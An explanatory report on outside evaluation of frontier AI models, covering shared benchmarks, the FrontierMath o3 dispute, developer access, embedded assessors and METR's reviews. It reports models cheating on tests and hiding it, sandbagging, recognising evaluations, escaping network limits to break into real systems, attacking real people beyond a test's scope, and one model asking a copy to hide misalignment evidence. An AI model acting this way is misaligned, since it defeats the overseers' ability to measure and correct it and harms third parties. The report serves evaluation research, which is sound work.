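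Changing the tasks seems to have mattered more than changing the software. GPT-5's time horizon rose 55% in the revision, from 138 to 214 minutes, and METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation. METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect could not have revealed a fault common to both. Still, the results suggest that shared tasks are a bigger concern for two testers than shared software, provided the software is well made.

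### Scoring rules and AI graders

A program can score a test with fixed answers by comparing each answer with the key. Open-ended answers are harder to score. In SecureBio's World-Class Bio test, for example, graders mark them against a list of points that an answer must or must not contain. UK AISI's *Inspect* includes tools for having an AI model do the marking.

Two testers who use the same rubric and the same AI grader will tend to repeat the grader's mistakes. Switching to another company's model may help less than they expect, because Hossain and colleagues found that leading AI judges from different companies often err on the same answers.

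OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that graders, datasets and policies change over time, so scores for disallowed content are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards. An outsider using last year's grader could therefore get a different score from OpenAI for the same answers.

### FrontierMath and the o3 score

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. It had produced the problems with more than 60 mathematicians. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson reported in *FrontierMath* (2024) that no leading model solved more than 2% of them.

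According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and paid for 300 problems, which it owns. It has the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only before OpenAI presented o3 in December. Many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. A complaint appeared on the forum LessWrong. Epoch replied there, under the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, had apologised.

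At the December presentation, OpenAI said that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said this took "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power on each problem. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the figure. But he told critics that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the withheld problems, The Decoder reported.

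OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own findings two days later. Epoch found that the released model solved about 10% of the problems it was tested on.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or allowed more computing, or the scores may differ because OpenAI tested on an early set of 180 problems and Epoch on a later set of 290. The choice of problems probably explains only part of the gap. o3 scored 10% on Epoch's 290 problems, which means it solved about 29. Even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on those.

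The model had also changed. Dataconomy reported that the public o3 was tuned for chat and product use and had less computing power available than the December version. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on abstract puzzles, found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

OpenAI's published results included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's 10%, so the episode is poor evidence that OpenAI invented or miscalculated its score. But Epoch's run showed that the headline figure did not describe the product customers received, which is the kind of problem a rerun can catch.

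Epoch's evaluation could not show whether the test measured what it was supposed to. OpenAI held the solutions to 250 of the 300 problems, so it had the answers to at least 240 of the 290 that Epoch used. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the solutions, but if it had, Epoch's score would have been too high, like OpenAI's own.

The answer key was a bigger problem. At launch, second reviewers checked a random sample of problems for Epoch AI and found errors in about 1 in 20. In a later analysis, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the corrected version released that June, for which Epoch fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the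 350.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board after the errors were corrected, while the models' rankings stayed broadly similar. Everyone who had used the old version had been underestimating the models, and rerunning it with the same answer key would not have revealed this. Epoch found the errors by examining the problems. In one public example, several models had correctly answered the question as written, but the question contained a mistake and the key gave a different answer.

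After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they took part, and to publish such arrangements. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens because they were increasingly running out. Two months later it fixed a grader that had rejected correct answers to one of the hardest problems from five configurations of OpenAI's models.

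Epoch AI also built a test made of unsolved problems, launched in July 2026, which its *About FrontierMath* describes as developed independently and owned by Epoch alone. Since nobody knows the answers, there is no answer key to leak. Instead, a program checks whether a proposed solution has the required properties, and Epoch tests each program on similar problems with known solutions. Anyone can buy access to these programs, though OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

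This design removes some shared errors and leaves others. The problems must have solutions that a computer can check, which favours areas such as combinatorics and number theory and excludes many important questions. Every tester who uses the set therefore gets the same partial view of mathematical ability. Another Epoch AI set, with 68 problems, relies on Lean, a language for computer-verifiable proofs. Google's Formal Conjectures project supplied 50 of the formal statements. Lean reliably rejects invalid proofs, but if a statement doesn't express the intended problem, Lean will accept a proof of the wrong thing for every tester.

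### Why testers share tasks anyway

Common tasks make results comparable. SecureBio's dashboard shows its scores for models from nine companies, covering more than three years. If each company had used its own biology test, a reader could not tell whether a higher score meant a more capable model or an easier test.

Shared tasks also make a disagreement easier to explain. When Epoch and OpenAI got different FrontierMath scores for o3, the possible causes were the set of problems, the harness, the computing budget and the version of the model. If they had used unrelated mathematics tests, the difference between the tests could have explained the whole gap. METR had run the same tasks on both Vivaria and Inspect, so it could compare results task by task, and it found significant differences on only three tasks.

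Inspect's collection of ready-made evaluations gives each one a comparability number, which changes when new scores can no longer be compared with old ones. UK AISI's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example in which two runs of a machine learning benchmark have the numbers 3 and 4, so a user should read the list of changes before concluding that one model is better.

There is also a practical argument for sharing software. Apollo Research switched from its own testing software to Inspect after a three-month trial. Inspect had features that Apollo said would have taken months to build. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo argues that the benefits grow as more people use the same framework, because tasks become easier to exchange and evaluators can spend more time on research. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, and when any of them fixes or introduces a bug,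 the change reaches every user who updates.

### How often reported scores disagree

Most published scores have no second score to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (52%). The share was only 7.2% among all the combinations that several parties had reported, probably because many of those reports used different measures.

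Even the higher figure is weak evidence that developers exaggerate. The 181 cases include differences between any organisations that reported the same measure, not only between a developer and an outsider, and the count does not show whose score was higher. The threshold also makes no allowance for chance. On the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's original hardest tier, solving three more raises a model's score by 6 percentage points, so two honestly reported runs could easily differ by that much.

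Readers usually cannot determine the cause of a disagreement from the published record. *Evaluation Cards* looked for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the maximum length of a model's answer. For 180 combinations that both the developer and a third party reported, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, and the third parties' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing details may exist in documents that the paper's software did not capture.

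The gaps are worst for tests of agents, where the harness and computing budget can change the result most. None of the agent results in the collection included the evaluation's plan or limits. Agent tests also had the largest share of results reported only by the developer, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

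## Access that the developer grants and limits

Outside testers can use their own tasks, software and graders, and anyone can test the public product, but only the developer can provide an unreleased version, switch off the safeguards or show the model's full reasoning. By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models meant for the public, and it grants deeper access when a test requires it. The access a developer grants affects which errors outside testers are likely to make.

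### The version of the model

The developer chooses which checkpoint outside evaluators test. An early checkpoint may lack abilities that the model gains later in training, so a clean result can make the finished model look safer than it is. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors of o3 received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, which reduces this risk.

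Testing only the final checkpoint also misses risks from developers' internal use of their models, which begins long before release. In 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught this, since the problem arose much earlier in development. Such risks depend partly on the company's monitoring and controls, which an outsider can't examine by sending prompts to a model.

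The developer also decides whether outside testers can use a model without its safeguards. A model with safeguards refuses dangerous requests, and testers who see only refusals can't tell whether it could have fulfilled them. For GPT-5, OpenAI let cybersecurity and biosafety testers use versions with and without safeguards. Testers need both to learn what the model can do and how much of that a customer could get from it.

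OpenAI uses extra training to make unprotected "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, and that training might change their abilities slightly. If the developer and an outside evaluator both test the same helpful-only model, any such change would skew their results in the same direction.

Testers also need to protect their private questions, which are useful only while developers haven't seen them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside testing has to protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's. OpenAI says it has offered testers "zero-data retention where needed", meaning that it doesn't store what they send. Without such a promise, testers who run their questions on the developer's servers may be revealing them to the developer.

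### Visible reasoning and testing time

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide the full text from customers. An outsider who can't read it may miss sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. OpenAI gave several of GPT-5's outside testers direct access to the reasoning so they could look for sandbagging. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading such text. The institute also warns that competition may push developers towards designs whose reasoning people can't read.

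Sandbagging is a particular problem for anyone who wants a second opinion, because the error originates in the model being tested. Apollo Research (2026) describes how a model that can deceive, and can tell a test from real use, could appear harmless in the test and behave differently afterwards. Such a model might recognise the developer's tests and an outside evaluator's tests equally well. Both organisations could then wrongly report that the model is harmless, even if they shared no staff, tasks or software. Access to the model's reasoning gives the outside evaluator a chance to notice, provided that the model writes down what it is doing.

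Some outside testers have had more than 20 working days with a model before its release, some have had less than a week, and some have had no access until the release. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in their software and rerun failed attempts. A rushed tester is more likely to underestimate the model than to overestimate it.

METR tested OpenAI's o3 on a short schedule in 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting that more elicitation effort would have produced higher scores, so its scores are better read as lower limits. METR also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, and the short schedule does not weaken that finding.

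A shortage of time for outside evaluators doesn't necessarily affect the developer's own test, since the developer has the model throughout training. When only the outsider is rushed, it is often wrong for reasons that don't affect the developer's test, like the poorly equipped outsider in the earlier example. But if a release date leaves both teams short of time, both may stop before they find the prompts or tools that would have revealed the ability.

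### Documents and staff

Outsiders can interpret some results only with the developer's records. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR used non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It tried to mark every conclusion that depended on this evidence.

Outside evaluators may not learn about a failure the developer already knows of if it withholds the record. They may also adopt the developer's view of what matters if it picks which records to share. The developer's staff can correct for both problems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

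Employees are useful in this way only if they can speak freely. METR requires private interviews, which keep managers out of the room. But OpenAI's disputed dismissal of researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR could make other employees cautious even in private. An outsider who interviews cautious employees may hear the company's account of a problem and mistake it for an independent one.

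### The hidden-objective experiment

In 2025, Anthropic tested what auditors can discover about a language model trained to have a hidden objective. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Anthropic's researchers added invented documents describing these errors to the model's training data, then trained it to exploit them and to hide that it did so.

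Four teams, none of which knew the objective, then investigated the model. Three had its training data and its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves), and all three found the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and used interpretability tools, which analyse the activity inside a model. The fourth team could only send the model queries and did not find the objective. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out that most third-party auditors work under the same restriction.

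The experiment is good evidence that competent people can question a model and still miss its hidden objective. It is weaker evidence about how much access helps. Only one team had restricted access, and if one of the four teams was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered more.

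The design also favoured anyone who could search the training data, because the researchers had put documents there that described the errors the model exploited. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data would not contain such documents. Auditors with full access might therefore do worse on such a model than these three teams did.

Being limited to queries matters less when testing ability. A tester can watch a model try to take over a network and see whether it succeeds. The experiment applies to such tests mainly when the model might fail on purpose. When the claim is about what a model is trying to do, a clean result from a tester who could only ask it questions deserves little weight, even if the developer got the same result by asking its own.

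### Employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access.

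Such arrangements are called embedded assessments. Evaluators had already tried short, narrow versions at both companies earlier in the year.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have workspace in Anthropic's offices, company equipment and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

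Anthropic says it made the arrangement with METR because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. METR can see this material and tell the public what it concludes.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine, along with seven principles. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each agreement has its own subject and limits.

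| Assessor | Subject | What OpenAI provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, computing power, talks with researchers | Six people for four months; restrictions on talking to staff whom OpenAI has not approved |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Access to model internals | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
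| METR | Misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour against the developer's intentions, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |

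Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He thinks they may satisfy a weaker promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. He also says Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

Von Arx raised similar objections in comments to NPR. By her reading, only two of the four assessors can really talk to employees, and none can see Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule makes it harder for a worried employee to alert the team to something it didn't know to ask about.

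OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. But an assessor can answer some questions without an employee's access. METR can choose its own priorities within OpenAI's largest training run and run its own experiments on the checkpoints, which may be enough to find misaligned behaviour there. The lack of Slack access and free conversation matters more for problems that nobody has yet thought to include in an agreement.

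### Whether deeper access costs independence

Apollo Research and the policy group GovAI both favour embedding. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can learn, but argues that an outsider can pool expertise from many companies in detecting scheming, which is when a model covertly works against its developers. An outsider can also examine secret material and report only a conclusion, which makes a developer's claim more credible.

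*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper, also describes practical benefits of having evaluators work on site. A developer can control sensitive material better in its own offices than on an outsider's computers, so it can show evaluators more. Evaluators on site can also follow up unexpected results more easily. A remote evaluator may need weeks of negotiation to see the relevant logs, while an embedded evaluator may be able to open them the same day.

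The drawback is that embedded evaluators rely more on the developer's systems, data and explanations. Some of that reliance does little harm. METR will have transcripts from OpenAI's training run and can search them with its own methods, so it may find behaviour that OpenAI overlooked. It will also have OpenAI's monitoring records, but if the monitor failed to flag a kind of cheating, an evaluator who worked only from those records would miss it too.

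In Transluce's pilot, too, staff will review OpenAI's tests and transcripts but can also run some of their own tests on the available models. The review may expose a badly designed test, and the staff's own tests could reveal something that OpenAI never tested for.

The earlier example shows when the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of independence. The developer's test missed 240 of 800 capable models, and a poorly equipped but independent outsider missed 144 of those 240. Suppose an embedded evaluator misses only 10% of capable models, or 80. In the worst case, the developer's test missed all 80 too, and the probability that a model lacks the capability after two clean results is 800/880, or 0.909. If the errors were independent, both tests would miss only 24 capable models, and the probability would be 0.971.

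Dependence therefore weakens the evidence, but the embedded evaluator still provides stronger evidence than the poorly equipped one, whose clean result left the reader at 0.847. This holds for any embedded evaluator that misses fewer than 18% of capable models, however much its errors overlap with the developer's, because it can't miss more than 144 models in total.

When the miss rate is above 18%, the overlap with the developer's evaluation determines the result, which is why the earlier outside evaluator that shared the developer's harness left the reader's probability at only 0.825. The true miss rates of embedded evaluators are unknown, but the hidden-objective experiment suggests that access could help a lot in detecting concealed aims.

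This comparison also assumes that both outsiders are asking the same question. An outsider without access to a company's offices and records can't test at all whether the company's monitors cover all of its internal models. For such questions, the alternative to an embedded evaluator is taking the developer's word.

Still, an evaluator with excellent access can end up with an uncertain answer. Brookings makes this objection in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early product of its high access to the company, METR tried to establish how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

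When evidence is ambiguous, an evaluator may settle on the interpretation preferred by the developer's staff, because they know the systems best. The evaluator can guard against this by writing down its own interpretation before hearing theirs, or by running a test whose result would depend on which interpretation is correct.

Other outsiders can't easily repeat such work, either. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. If only six people may see the records behind a conclusion, nobody else outside the company can check whether those six read the records correctly. A university group can rerun a public benchmark that needs only ordinary access, though such a benchmark reveals less about the company.

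Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, object to the whole arrangement. Outside evaluation usually happens because a developer agrees to it or pays for it, and either way the developer controls the terms. They argue that embedding makes evaluation on company terms seem normal. They also argue that it narrows outside testing to the developer's concerns and neglects the interests of businesses and members of the public who use AI systems in settings the developer never examined.

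Their objection also applies when an embedded evaluator makes no mistakes. The evaluator could answer every question correctly and still leave a false impression if the developer had chosen only questions likely to have reassuring answers. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that a finding apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluator examined. By that standard, a clean result from METR on OpenAI's largest training run would support no conclusion about OpenAI's other runs.

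A developer that volunteers access can also withdraw it. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank supervisor's powers come from the law. An evaluator who expects to need access again has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt. Proposals for a legal right of access are meant to remove that incentive.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. The GovAI paper proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A developer could refuse an access request only for a specific reason, which it would have to share with the evaluator.

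OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has no such default, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo's agreement also lets it publicly explain the limits of its work. These disclosures let readers tell whether an evaluator found no problems after seeing the relevant logs or after OpenAI refused to share them, though they don't reduce the number of problems that evaluators miss.

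## Help and information supplied by the developer

An outside evaluator can have access to a model without knowing how to run it well. The developer's staff have had months to learn which prompts, tools and settings make the model perform best, while an outsider may have a few weeks. A poor setup makes a model look less capable than it is, so outsiders often accept advice, software and test results from the developer. This help usually makes their results more accurate, but also more likely to be wrong in the same way as the developer's.

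Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks when run as well as possible. The developer measures 45% with its own method, and an outside evaluator working alone measures 30%. If the evaluator adopts the developer's method, its result rises to 45% and its error falls from 30 points to 15. But the two results now match, and a reader who takes the match as confirmation will be more confident in an estimate that is still 15 points too low.

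The outsider can reduce this problem by testing the model with both its own method and the developer's, and publishing both scores. If its own method reached 50%, the developer's 45% would be too low, provided the extra successes were genuine. If its own method reached only 30%, readers would learn how much the outsider's result depended on the developer's help. But testing twice takes more money and time.

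### Whether the developer's harness makes a difference

An outside evaluator loses little by using its own harness if the developer's is no better. In February, METR (2026) checked whether the developer's harness was better for two models. METR normally uses one of two general harnesses. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and acts again. Before each action, Triframe also has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised their own coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, for their own models.

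METR measured the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with two harnesses, ReAct and Claude Code, and that of GPT-5 with Triframe and Codex. To see whether luck could explain the differences, it compared the harnesses in repeated random samples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what two equally good harnesses would produce. Codex beat Triframe, METR's harness, in only 14.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

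To check whether the company harnesses had done badly because it had set them up wrongly, METR read the transcripts of tasks on which they fell far behind. Some of the failures were correct answers that the scoring code had rejected for containing extra spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored them. METR also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

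Other failures seemed to come from the way the companies' harnesses work. People normally check on Codex and Claude Code as they work, but METR's tests have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering to do more. In one task that allowed only a limited number of queries, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of them in a script that didn't print the results.

These results suggest that METR could test both models with its own software without losing much accuracy, but they don't show that any of the four harnesses brought out a model's full ability. In preliminary measurements, each model had done better with the METR harness used here than with METR's other one, so METR compared the company products with its stronger harness. METR thought that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better, though it doubted that the time horizon would more than double.

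Both models are over a year old, and both company harnesses are products available to outsiders. A developer may have better methods that it uses only internally, and outsiders can't compare their own harnesses with software they haven't seen.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also let METR read the model's raw reasoning, supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, and updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes that project as a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

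METR tried to use its own software tasks to measure the model's time horizon. As defined in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 50% time horizon of 11 hours means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert 11 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with ReAct. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to check its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways, each counting these attempts differently.

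| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not meaningful, because the estimate is far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. By comparison, METR had put the horizon of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an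 interval of 75 to 350 minutes.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities and the scores on other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared.

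The table shows METR's own contribution at each of the seven stages of the evaluation.

| Stage | METR's own contribution | OpenAI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether the model's abilities created a risk of catastrophic loss of control | The definition of the Critical level |
| Tasks | Its own set of software tasks | None in METR's measurement |
| Checkpoint | None | The final checkpoint and the railfree version |
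| Elicitation | The ReAct harness | The Codex setup guide |
| Scoring | Detecting cheating and counting it in three ways | The raw reasoning, which can help to expose cheating |
| Interpretation | Rejecting all three estimates as unreliable; judging the long-term trend | Other benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and reports of internal incidents |
| Publication | The text and its conclusions | Review and approval before release |

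METR controlled the tasks and the scoring, but its measurement failed at those stages, so it had to rely more on OpenAI's information to interpret the results. METR's conclusion rests partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores, so a reader who has already taken those scores into account would count them twice by treating the conclusion as fully independent evidence.

If GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on the benchmarks and OpenAI didn't notice, OpenAI's benchmark scores are too high, and METR's conclusion that the model was not exceptional is more likely to be right than the scores suggest. If OpenAI didn't draw out the model's full ability, the scores are too low, and METR may have underestimated the model for the same reason. The long-term trend doesn't depend on OpenAI's tests of this model, but it describes earlier models, so METR can't tell from it whether this one had jumped ahead of them.

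METR still added evidence that OpenAI's scores could not, by reporting a high rate of cheating on tasks it had written and showing how much a capability estimate could depend on how that cheating was treated. The rate may partly reflect METR's setup, since METR thinks that the prompts in a harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

Evaluators are likely to face this difficulty more often as models become too capable for existing tests. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which was at the limit of its method. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming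 harder to measure. Developers' own tests can become too easy at the same time, so that both developers and outside evaluators lose their best measurements and have to rely more on judgment.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises tests can mislead the developer and every outside evaluator at once. Even if few models do this, it limits how much evaluators can learn from more tests. Suppose that 40 of the 800 capable models in the earlier example, or 5%, recognise every test and hide the ability. Each tester still misses 240 capable models, including these 40, and its other errors are independent of the other testers' errors. Three clean results then raise the probability that a model lacks the ability to 0.937, compared with 0.974 if all errors were independent. Further tests cannot raise it above 0.952, because those 40 models would produce a clean result every time.

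Nobody knows how often models recognise that they are being tested, but outside testers found signs of it in 2026. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its own circumstances (situational awareness) and reasoned about the evaluation environment. GPT-5 had sometimes addressed an imaginary user at the end of METR's harness tests, apparently without realising that the evaluation was automated. A model can recognise a test without hiding its abilities, and METR did not report that GPT-5.6 Sol hid any. It did cheat, which shows that attention to the scoring system can also make a model look more capable than it is.

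An accident during a British government test provided evidence about a model's behaviour. The AI Security Institute had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

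Mythos 5 may have attacked because it thought everything it could reach was part of the simulation. The institute, which published its own investigation alongside Anthropic's, replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, which counts against the explanation, although the model may not have believed what it was told.

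The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. Training may have made them safer, or they may have behaved better because they recognised the test. If Anthropic ran a similar scenario and got the same result, that would not show which explanation was right, because recognition could affect both tests equally.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as intended, it is hard to know whether training simply taught the models to do well on such benchmarks. If so, outsiders who used similar tests would see the same misleading improvement.

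When METR tested GPT-5, it had an AI review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to leave it out. METR therefore credited OpenAI for not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. But an outsider who only runs the finished model can't see how the developer trained it, so METR's best protection against an error shared by both testers depends partly on the developer's account of that training.

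METR was also somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was visible. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported internal incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring caught these problems, it would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

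That inference works best if the worse problems would be about as easy to see. A model could be careless about cheating on a software task and much more careful about something it had stronger reasons to hide. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It thought that ruling this out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release doesn't provide.

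Evidence from ordinary use is less affected by this problem, because a model working for a customer has less reason to treat the task as a test. METR has used such evidence in its assessments of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low.

### What METR's reviews found

Those assessments mostly review Anthropic's evidence and reasoning rather than measuring its models again. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows what a careful reviewer can discover without new measurements. In that section of its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating scientific research.

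Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%, so the scale is much too coarse to support a claim that the risk is very low.

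METR also thought that the survey might have steered employees towards reassuring answers. Employees read in the opening lines that Anthropic would use the results to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key table asked them about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic asked them what they meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

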